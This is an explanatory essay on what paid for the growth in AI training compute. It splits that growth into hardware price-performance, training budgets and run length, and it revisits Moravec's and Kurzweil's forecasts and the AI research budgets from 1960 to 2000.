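# What paid for the growth in AI training compute: cheaper hardware, larger budgets or longer runs

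## What does it mean to split compute growth into prices, budgets and training time?

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) by having a computer work through large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, and it has grown enormously since about 2010. CSET's *AI and Compute*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that first made deep learning popular. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and estimates that the 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³. If GPT-3 is the 2020 model in CSET's comparison, training compute has grown roughly a billionfold since 2012.

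Training compute grew because chips became faster, a dollar bought more computation, companies spent more dollars, and training runs lasted longer. Splitting the growth means assigning a share of it to each of these factors. The arithmetic is easy, but there are two natural ways to do it, and they give different answers for the same training runs.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. Nvidia's H100, a chip used in many large training runs, has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

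That figure is for 16-bit numbers. The chip typically runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act both count operations the same way at any precision. So some of the apparent improvement in hardware speed in the historical record comes from a switch to less precise numbers.

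A model's total training compute can be estimated in two ways, which usually agree to within a factor of two. The first uses the model's design: for most language models, training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The second uses the hardware and how long it ran. Only the second helps explain what paid for the growth in compute, because it divides the total into things that somebody had to buy or wait for. Parameter and token counts don't show how much was spent or how long training took.

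### The physical identity

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, write the hardware formula as a product of four terms. In a slightly different order:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × run length

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the run achieves. It stays well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

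Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, is a reasonable test of the four-term product. The design formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute. At 40% utilisation, the middle of the range, the product implies a run of about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that the same study reports as usual for leading systems.

Developers often publish less than this. OpenAI reported only that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the number of Nvidia V100 chips times the number of days. Epoch AI multiplies that by the chip's 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, an assumed utilisation of 0.3 and the 86,400 seconds in a day, and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. This total can't be split into number of chips and training time, because 2,500 chip-days could be 250 chips for ten days or 50 chips for fifty.

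The terms can also substitute for one another. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus supercomputer could complete GPT-3's original two-week training run in under two hours. The total compute would be the same, with far more chip speed making up for the shorter run.

### The money identity

The other way to write training compute has only two terms:

training compute = training budget × operations per dollar

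This is true by definition, but it is useful because budgets are mostly secret. If compute grows faster than the number of operations a dollar buys, budgets must have grown to make up the difference. Epoch AI used this reasoning when it found that training compute was growing faster than Moore's law would predict (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) and treated the gap as growth in spending.

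"Training budget" here means the money spent on computing for one run. It excludes salaries and any experiments before the final run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of four well-known models.

The hardware cost of one run is harder to determine because the hardware is still there when the run ends. Suppose a laboratory pays $10 million for 1,000 chips, expects them to last 1,000 days, and uses them for a 50-day training run. The acquisition cost is the whole $10 million. The amortised cost is the part of the price that the run uses up, here 50 days out of 1,000, or $500,000. Cottier and colleagues estimate a similar gap for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with $800 million to acquire the hardware and $40 million in amortised cost, which includes electricity.

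Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come along, whereas the invented laboratory charges an equal amount for each day. They value a chip that is a year old when training starts at 72% of its purchase price, and charge the run for the value the chip loses during training. The same run therefore costs less, in amortised terms, on older chips.

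Both measures are legitimate. Amortised cost suits questions about whether training pays over several years, and acquisition cost suits questions about who can afford to try at all. For splitting up compute growth, though, the choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. In the simple case of equal slices:

acquisition cost = number of chips × price per chip

amortised cost = number of chips × price per chip × (run length ÷ hardware life)

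Divide training compute by each of these. Price-performance is the speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in other words peak speed per chip divided by price per chip (in inflation-adjusted dollars), and the results are:

operations per acquisition dollar = price-performance × utilisation × run length

operations per amortised dollar = price-performance × utilisation × hardware life

When hardware cost is amortised, a run is charged only for the time it uses the hardware, so a run twice as long costs twice as much and performs twice as many operations. If cost instead means the full price of acquiring the hardware, a longer run performs more operations for the same outlay. The three-way split into prices, budgets and training time therefore depends on using acquisition cost, because an amortised budget already includes training time.

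### Log shares

Both identities are products, so growth in their terms multiplies. If a budget and the number of operations per dollar both grow tenfold, compute grows a hundredfold. There is no obvious way to divide this increase between the two in ordinary units. If compute starts at 1, it rises by 99. The bigger budget alone would have added 9, and so would the better price alone. The other 81 arises only because both grew.

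Logarithms get round this by turning the product into a sum. The log share of a factor is

log share = log(growth of the factor) ÷ log(growth of training compute)

and in the example each factor gets one half. Epoch AI splits compute growth by this rule. (Strictly, it divides by the sum of the factors' logarithms, which comes to the same thing when every run has complete data.) The base of the logarithm makes no difference. Base 2 is handy because the logarithm then counts doublings. Nor does it matter whether one uses growth per year or growth over the whole period, provided growth is steady. A factor that shrinks gets a negative share, and the others then come to more than 100% between them.

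Log shares are also much more reliable for a decade than for two or three years, because errors in the data matter less when total growth is larger. Epoch AI treats even its most confident estimates of training compute as accurate only to within a factor of 3, and its speculative ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of about 31. An error of a factor of 3 at one end changes the total logarithm by about 5% if compute grew a billionfold, but by about a third if it grew thirtyfold.

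### One example, three answers

Some years later, the laboratory that had 1,000 chips trains a second model. It now has eight times as many chips, each four times as fast, and it trains for twice as long.

| | First run | Second run | Growth | Doublings | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8× | 3 | 3/6 |
| Peak speed per chip | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 4× | 2 | 2/6 |
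| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 1× | 0 | 0 |
| Run length | 50 days | 100 days | 2× | 1 | 1/6 |
| Training compute | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 64× | 6 | 6/6 |

The first chips cost $10,000 each. The new ones cost $20,000 but are four times as fast, so price-performance has doubled. The acquisition cost has risen from $10 million to $160 million. If the new chips also last 1,000 days, the second run uses up a tenth of their life, and the amortised cost has risen from $500,000 to $16 million.

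| Budget measured as | Growth of budget | Share of budget | Share of price-performance | Share of run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | 16× | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Amortised cost | 32× | 5/6 | 1/6 | (inside the budget) |

Both tables describe the same two runs, but hardware's share of the growth is one third in the first table and one sixth in the second, and the budget's share is two thirds in the first and five sixths in the second.

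The physical and money terms don't match one to one, for two reasons. First, extra chips and extra days both cost money. They are separate terms in the physical identity, but both are part of the budget on the amortised view. Second, a chip's price can rise with its speed. A chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive adds a doubling to speed per chip and nothing to price-performance. In the example, one of the two doublings in chip speed is of this kind, so it appears in the second table as a larger budget. Conversely, a chip that halves in price at the same speed adds a doubling to price-performance and nothing to speed per chip.

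A published share for "hardware" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which identity it came from. A reader who took the one third in the first table as the contribution of *cheaper* hardware would get twice the true figure.

Studies are also hard to compare because they rarely cover the same models, and the identities, though exact for any one run, need not hold between averages over different sets of runs. By the definitions above, growth in acquisition cost should be close to growth in amortised cost divided by growth in run length. Cottier and colleagues checked this and got 2.5 times a year by one method and 2 by the other, a difference they attributed to the different models in the two analyses.

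### A share is not a cause

Log shares measure how much each term changed, but they don't show what would have happened if one of the terms had stayed constant.

In the amortised row of the second table, price-performance accounts for one of the six doublings. The table can't show how large the second run would have been without that improvement, because that depends on how much the laboratory would then have spent. If it had spent the same money, the second run would have been 32 times the size of the first instead of 64. But its directors may have agreed to spend 32 times as much only because each dollar bought twice the computation, and would otherwise have stopped at 8 times. In that case, the run would have lost three doublings instead of one. Or the laboratory may have needed a 64-fold run to keep up with a rival and would have paid whatever it took, in which case the price improvement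 saved money but had no effect on compute.

Some causes of compute growth have no term of their own in either identity. Getting 8,000 chips to work on one model takes fast networks and good methods for dividing up the calculation. Without these, the extra chips would sit idle or never be bought. Improvements in them appear as more chips or higher utilisation in the physical identity, and as a larger budget or more operations per dollar in the money identity.

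Writers often mix up splitting compute growth into terms with explaining what caused it. In 2018 OpenAI described the growth of training compute as partly due to chips that perform more operations for a given price, but "primarily propelled" by researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Operations per price is a term in the money identity and the number of chips is a term in the physical one, but willingness to pay is a motive and appears in neither. OpenAI may well have been right about the history, but no split of the growth rate could have shown it. Epoch AI calls the terms of its own split "drivers", which could lead readers to the same confusion.

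Epoch AI was more careful in its study of training compute, where it found strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. It suggested that early experiments had been small relative to the computing available, so they could grow very fast until they needed large dedicated clusters. But it was not confident in that explanation and said it lacked the information to tell what had caused the slowdown.

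Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the fullest case in the late 1990s that falling computing costs would advance machine intelligence. A small log share for price-performance would count against this causal claim, and a large one would support it, only under some assumption about how budgets would have changed if prices had stayed constant.

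## What did Moravec and Kurzweil say falling computing costs would do?

Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil was an inventor who had worked on speech recognition. Around the turn of the century, both forecast that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Both expected falling computing costs to benefit machine intelligence, and each made more than one claim about how.

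The access claim is that AI performance improves at the pace researchers gain computing power, however they pay for it. The price-only claim is that falling computing costs are enough to drive AI progress even if budgets stay roughly fixed. The feedback claim is that falling costs attract more money, so rising budgets are part of the same process. If larger budgets paid for most of the growth in training compute, that would be consistent with the access claim and count against the price-only claim. It would support the feedback claim only if cheaper computing made the budgets grow.

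### The hardware for one mind

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's job would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

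Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because he took that fraction from the ratio of the two figures and had no separate measurement of it.

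The journal published readers' objections and Moravec's replies in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Robin Hanson and others, 1998). Anders Sandberg compared the brain and retina by number of neurons instead of volume. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. But Sandberg also made a rough calculation from the links between groups of cells in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution could as easily have produced two small neurons as one twice the size. He accepted that the retina might not be typical, and said this could make his estimate either too high or too low.

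Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. The higher estimate delays the predicted date by only about eight years, because 200 is slightly less than eight doublings and both men thought computing power per dollar was by then doubling about once a year.

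### A thousand dollars' worth of computer

Both men measured progress by the speed that $1,000 buys, which is price-performance as defined in the money identity. Moravec plotted it for 150 machines built since 1900. By his account, computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that rate, he wrote, hardware fit for humanlike robots would arrive in the 2020s, and home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

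Moravec's date left some room for a slowdown. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) wrote that personal computers costing a few thousand dollars passed 100 MIPS in 1997. They had to become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings. They would have reached that speed in 2017 if they doubled every year, and in 2027 if they doubled every 18 months.

Neither man thought prices would keep falling by themselves. Moravec recalled that engineers had predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s and again in 1996, when the cost of a new chip factory was approaching a billion dollars. The first time, companies had redirected enormous resources to turn laboratory ideas into products, and he expected the industry to do so again. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He argued that integrated circuits were only the fifth technology to make computing cheaper,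 after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and that a sixth would replace them, probably three-dimensional chips. Both accounts therefore involve heavy spending on making better computers.

### Why AI had to wait for cheap machines

In 1998, Moravec thought brain-scale hardware was close. The largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors ten years later to be more than powerful enough.

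Moravec expected nobody to use supercomputers for AI. He argued that they were for scientific calculations that nothing cheaper could do, and that nobody would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when there were millions of real ones to hire. He concluded that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable". He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

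The gap between the two dates therefore comes from the budget. A $20 million machine costs 20,000 times as much as a $1,000 one, which is a little over 14 doublings. If a supercomputer could match the brain in 2008 and prices halved every year, a $1,000 machine would do so in about 2022. Kurzweil's essay has a similar gap, with supercomputers reaching the power of a brain by 2010 and personal computers around 2020.

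This is the closest that Moravec comes to the price-only claim, and it depends on his forecast that nobody would pay for the hardware early. He said that a large budget could supply it more than a decade sooner, so he never claimed that only falling prices could.

David Villa, another commentator, challenged this point. He thought $20 million was a reasonable price for proving that machine intelligence was possible, given what governments spent on particle physics. He also argued that if $20 million could buy a machine close to human level, $30 million or $40 million might buy one that surpassed it, and such machines could then help to improve themselves.

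Moravec answered that the project would need at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people thought AI would repay the investment. He said atomic physics had been in the same position until the atomic bomb. He was also willing to wait because computer power was growing exponentially with time, compared with "the merely linear increases bought by money". He preferred to work towards AI around 2020 without a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner.

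In numbers, the argument is

years saved = doubling time of price-performance × log₂(budget multiple)

If prices halve every year, a budget ten times as large reduces the wait for a given amount of computing power by 3.3 years, and one a hundred times as large reduces it by 6.6 years, which isn't much for the cost. If prices take two years to halve, the same budgets save twice as much time, so Moravec's case for waiting was strongest at the very fast rate he saw in the late 1990s.

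Moravec also considered a larger budget only as a one-time crash programme, not as several decades of rising spending. Twice the money buys only twice the computing, but budgets can also grow year after year. A budget that doubles every year adds as many doublings to training compute as a price that halves every year.

He did say, in a reply to Villa, that if companies began to sell useful robots in large numbers, market forces would bring in investment "dwarfing any government program". This is a version of the feedback claim, and it concerns money for AI itself. But his forecast does not depend on that claim.

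### The access claim

Moravec's main claim, which opens his abstract, was that AI machines tend to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware. As evidence, he listed tasks and the computing power at which programs began to manage them. A vision program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a patch of grey at 10 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text became good when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once those computers passed 100 MIPS.

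This was a minority view at the time. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had thought existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

The access claim does not imply the price-only claim, and Moravec's own history of the field gives a reason to distinguish them. By his account, computing became cheaper for about thirty years, but budgets per machine fell just as fast, so the power available to a typical AI program hardly rose.

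Hanson doubted the evidence. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought those fields depended on computer speed. They had chosen problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, meaning facts and rules that somebody had to put into the program. Examples taken from vision, speech and chess would therefore show progress following hardware even if it didn't do so elsewhere. Moravec replied, in part, that these researchers were wrong, because most human intelligence is unconscious and takes a lot of computing as well as a lot of knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers an enormous machine overnight. But he thought that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions at the time, which is a more limited claim than the one in the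 abstract.

Hanson also asked why, if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, most researchers shouldn't be dismissed and the rest given supercomputers. Moravec replied with a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and that the workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year. He also assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The model starts with 1,000 researchers, who have $100 million of computing between them. Moravec then divided that computing among fewer and fewer people.

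| Researchers | Computing for each, per year | Year in which the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Giving each researcher a hundred times as much computing saves only six years. Moravec doubted that ten people could use the time well, because research takes a lot of trial and error and some luck, and a thousand people get more chances than ten. He added that an AI costing $10 million a year to run would have few uses. Hanson replied that the model still needed a rule for how discoveries depend on the number of people and the speed of their machines. Without one, he said, the best plan might be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

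A more important gap, for the question of what paid for the growth in compute, is that the model holds total spending on computing constant. Moravec varied how researchers shared the computing and let its price fall, so any gain over time has to come from the lower price.

### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's data were 49 calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century. When he plotted calculations per second per $1,000 on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth gives a straight line, the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula:

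calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 ÷ 6.00)^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00)

The power of ten is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5 in 1900 and 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4 in 2000. The curve is unusual because the year appears in an exponent inside another exponent. This is double exponential growth, and its doubling time keeps getting shorter.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in that year |
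|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |

Kurzweil derived his dates directly from this curve. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses a rounder estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a brain. It predicts that this much computing power would cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the power of all human brains together in 2049.

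For the years from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's 2001 essay counts a simpler kind of calculation, used in neural networks, which he assumed was at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary one. He estimated that this assumption puts the trend about six years ahead. It makes costs appear to fall faster, as does the later move to less precise numbers in AI chips.

### The equations behind the curve

Kurzweil offered a model to explain why growth should speed up. Its two main variables are V, the computing power per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The derivation below follows the 2005 appendix.

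He first assumed that power per dollar is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He then assumed that better computers help people to learn faster how to build the next ones, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V:

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the amount by which W grows per unit of time, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Something that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), then

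W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t)

V is proportional to W, so it grows exponentially too, with a constant doubling time of 0.69 ÷ (c₁c₂). Because the doubling time is constant, this first version can't produce the bend in Kurzweil's data.

He therefore added a third variable, N, for spending on computing. He assumed that it also grows exponentially:

N = c₃ × e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing in use, which is spending multiplied by power per dollar:

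dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t) × W

Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, which is c₁c₂N. In the first version this rate was constant. Now it rises with spending. Adding up the growth over time gives

W = W₀ × e^((c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) × e^(c₄t))

This is the double exponential, and V follows the same curve. W₀ is now only a constant, slightly different from the knowledge at the start. The 2001 essay sets out the same model, but its final formula has t² in the exponent when multiplied out, which makes growth faster than exponential but slower than double exponential.

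The model is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own figures. Since the growth rate of V is proportional to N, spending only has to triple for the doubling time to fall from three years to one. When matched to the fitted formula, the model implies that spending rose 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, or about 1.2% a year. The appendix gives the resources available for computation as about a trillion dollars a year. Dividing by 3.4 gives nearly $300 billion a year for 1900, which is implausible because the machines on the chart at that time were census tabulators. Spending on computing must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, so a given increase in spending must have sped up progress far less than the model assumes. Letting c₂ fall as the easier improvements run out might fix this.

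The shape of the curve isn't evidence for the role of spending either, because the appendix also derives a double exponential without N, the spending term. That derivation assumes that knowledge becomes more useful as it becomes more connected. A bend in the price data fits both derivations equally well.

### What the N in the equations pays for

N in the product NV is the world's total spending on computing, not the budget of a training run, although NV has the same form as the money identity. Doubling N leaves V unchanged at first but makes it grow twice as fast from then on. A laboratory that doubles its training budget gets a run twice as large at once, but computers improve no faster than before unless the order is big enough to affect the chip industry.

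In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil stated the feedback claim in words. As a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, "greater resources are deployed toward the further progress of that process". This too concerns money spent on improving computers. The claim could easily be extended to companies spending more on AI because computing is cheaper, but the equations do not include this effect.

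Kurzweil's equations contain no feedback from prices to spending. Spending, N, grows at its own rate, c₄, regardless of V, so it would keep growing even if computers stopped improving. Kurzweil did suggest a link in the appendix, where he wrote that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow, but he left it out of the mathematics.

The result changes if spending is proportional to computing power per dollar, so that N = kV. Then dW/dt is proportional to W², and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil considered growth of that form and rejected it, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential better. A workable feedback model would need some limit on how strongly spending responds to prices, and he did not propose one.

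Kurzweil was more cautious than Moravec about the access claim. He thought enough hardware was a "necessary but not sufficient" condition and that the software was more important. His dates are for when the hardware would be affordable, so they support the price-only claim only when combined with his expectation that the software would be ready in time.

### Running a mind and making one

The $1,000 computer in both forecasts is meant to run a mind, and its power is measured in instructions or calculations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model. Running a mind and training a model can require very different amounts of hardware. The peak speed of a single H100 chip is ten times Moravec's figure for a brain and a tenth of Kurzweil's 2005 figure. (An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small on this scale.) Meta trained Llama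 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 H100s.

Both men knew that creating an intelligent program was a separate task from running it. Kurzweil described spending years training a computer to recognise speech, after which anyone could download the result in seconds. But he thought the most promising way to create a whole mind was to scan a human brain and copy its design. The main expense would then have been research and scanning, and the price of a training run would have mattered much less.

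Moravec came closer to what happened. He expected robot makers to process large sets of training data on big computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor. They would then copy the results into huge numbers of robots. By his other figures, such a machine would run at 10¹⁷ instructions per second and cost about $1 million, at $1,000 for every 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In a year it would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-3 and less than 1% of its estimate for Grok 4.

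The factory passage also weakens Moravec's argument that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop a single artificial human. If the result can be copied into a million robots, the machine costs $20 per robot. Training costs can be spread over all the copies, but each copy has its own running cost, which has to compete with a person's wage. Cheap hardware would still have mattered, because in 1998 an affordable robot had nowhere near the power to run such a mind. But the need for affordable robots limits what a company can spend on each one, and implies little about what it might spend on training. Moravec's closest estimate of that was in his reply to Villa, where he put the cost of a crash programme at hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

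## Did research budgets matter before deep learning?

By Moravec's account, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those running AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. AI groups used the improvement to buy cheaper machines. Those decades therefore give some idea of what falling hardware prices do for AI when budgets also fall.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. A common one was the IBM 704, which ran at "a good fraction of a MIPS". The first reasoning and translation programs were disappointing, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 persuaded the US government to keep supporting AI in case it suddenly succeeded. This moderate support paid for medium-sized machines such as the PDP-1 and PDP-6 from Digital Equipment Corporation.

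Military funding dropped sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and AI groups used DEC's PDP-10 for most of the 1970s. Stanford's AI laboratory got a faster version late in the decade only because DEC gave it one. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were competing for it.

Moravec gives a price for most of these machines, and the $1 million for the 1970s comes from the preview of his book. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming $3 million and half a MIPS for the first entry.

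| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed | Speed per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS | about 0.0002 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS | 0.001 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS | 0.01 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS | 0.1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS | 1 MIPS |

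A machine's speed is its price multiplied by the speed each dollar buys, so the money identity works here too. Between the PDP-10 and the personal computer of 1990, price-performance rose a thousandfold (ten doublings) while the machine's price fell a thousandfold (ten halvings), so speed stayed the same. Log shares can't be calculated in this case, because the log of total growth is zero and they would require dividing by it. In doublings, the split is +10 for price-performance and −10 for the budget. Measured from the 1960s machines instead, the split is about +12.6 and −11.6, which leaves one doubling of speed.

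The cancellation is partly arithmetic, because every machine in the table runs at about 1 MIPS, so a lower price automatically means more speed per dollar. The historical claim is that AI groups bought these machines while others kept paying millions for much faster ones.

The budget in this split is also the budget per machine, which can fall even if total spending doesn't. In the caption to his chart of AI computers in *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) attributes the stagnation to a decrease in funding and an increase in the number of machines. Researchers shared a PDP-10, but many later had their own workstations. A laboratory that replaced a $1 million PDP-10 with a hundred Sun-3s would have spent the same amount and had about a hundred times as much computing power. Its researchers would have waited less for their turn, but a program running alone on one machine would have run no faster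 than before.

As funding shrank, Moravec gave up on large budgets, and only then began forecasting from falling computer prices. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that in 1974 he put the brain at about 10¹² operations per second and thought that a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, linked together, might match it. An effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could have done it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for an effort like those of weapons laboratories, which would have taken about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he calculated when enough computing would cost $10,000 and got a date of 2020 or 2030.

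### Who kept the large machines

Moravec's later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) compares AI with nuclear weapons research. In the early 1960s, both fields used the supercomputers of the day. Weapons laboratories then upgraded repeatedly, while AI "limped for a decade on old hardware".

A laboratory that could still spend millions on one machine had nearly a hundred times the computing power of a typical AI group. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, which lists prices and relative speeds for several hundred computers, rates an $8 million Cray-1 supercomputer of 1978 at 86 times the speed of a VAX-11/780, the machine that Moravec counts as 1 MIPS.

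A few kinds of AI did keep access to the largest machines. Moravec names seismic oil exploration and the analysis of satellite images for spying, where good results were worth a lot of money. He says this work was secret, so it is hard to tell how well it went. In the preview of his book, he wrote only that such exceptions "probably exist".

Chess was the public exception. Winning programs brought computer makers free advertising worth millions of dollars, and from 1960 onwards IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored them. The sponsors often lent machines instead of buying them for the purpose. According to Moravec's reply to Hanson, the Control Data and Cray machines used in chess tournaments were new ones being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories.

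Between 1956 and 1997, the best chess programs' ratings rose from 800, a beginner's level, to more than 2,700, a world champion's level. The number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 10,000 times what an ordinary AI program had in 1997, or about 13 doublings more.

Much of that lead came from chips that could only play chess, so large budgets don't explain all of it. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at about 1,000 MIPS. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who, like Hanson, commented on Moravec's paper, guessed that a $20 programmable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips. At that price, matching Deep Blue would take less than $6,000 of extra hardware on top of a high-end desktop computer. If he was right, specialised design contributed at least as much to the lead as the sponsors' money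 did.

### After 1990

By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost $1,000, and Moravec saw no need for researchers to buy anything cheaper. From then on, better price-performance made their machines faster. He estimates that AI programs ran at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, or nine doublings in eight years. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, shows them at 1,000 MIPS in 2000. In the same decade programs began to recognise speech well, and robot vehicles drove across the country.

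McCallum's figures support the yearly doubling. A Dell personal computer that cost $2,999 in 1991 is rated 11, and one that cost $2,699 in 1995 is rated 140. That is almost four doublings in four years, at a slightly lower price. But some AI groups may also have bought more expensive machines. Moravec recalled in 2004 that robotics reached 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s on "expensive workstations".

The price-only claim therefore fits AI in the 1990s, when budgets were fixed, at least per machine, and falling hardware prices increased the compute that researchers could buy.

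### Whose computer sets the pace?

Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, wasn't sure what the stagnation was evidence of. In March 1998 he asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any AI researcher can use. If progress depends on the typical computer, his point about giving a few researchers supercomputers applies. If it depends on the most powerful one, Moravec had charted the wrong thing and needed to show the maximum computing power available to any AI researcher between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, supercomputers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

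Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer. Most of the few in existence were designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes, and even the national weather service had to make do with cheaper machines. (This is hard to square with his own history, in which AI programs of the early 1960s ran on supercomputers, unless he meant that AI groups used them without owning them.)

He agreed that a handful of AI laboratories had received Connection Machines, but said they were little used. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways to run his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The processors were slow to exchange data, and he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have matched it for much less money and trouble. A later model would have suited AI better, but the smallest version cost a few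 million dollars, and no AI project he knew of could afford it.

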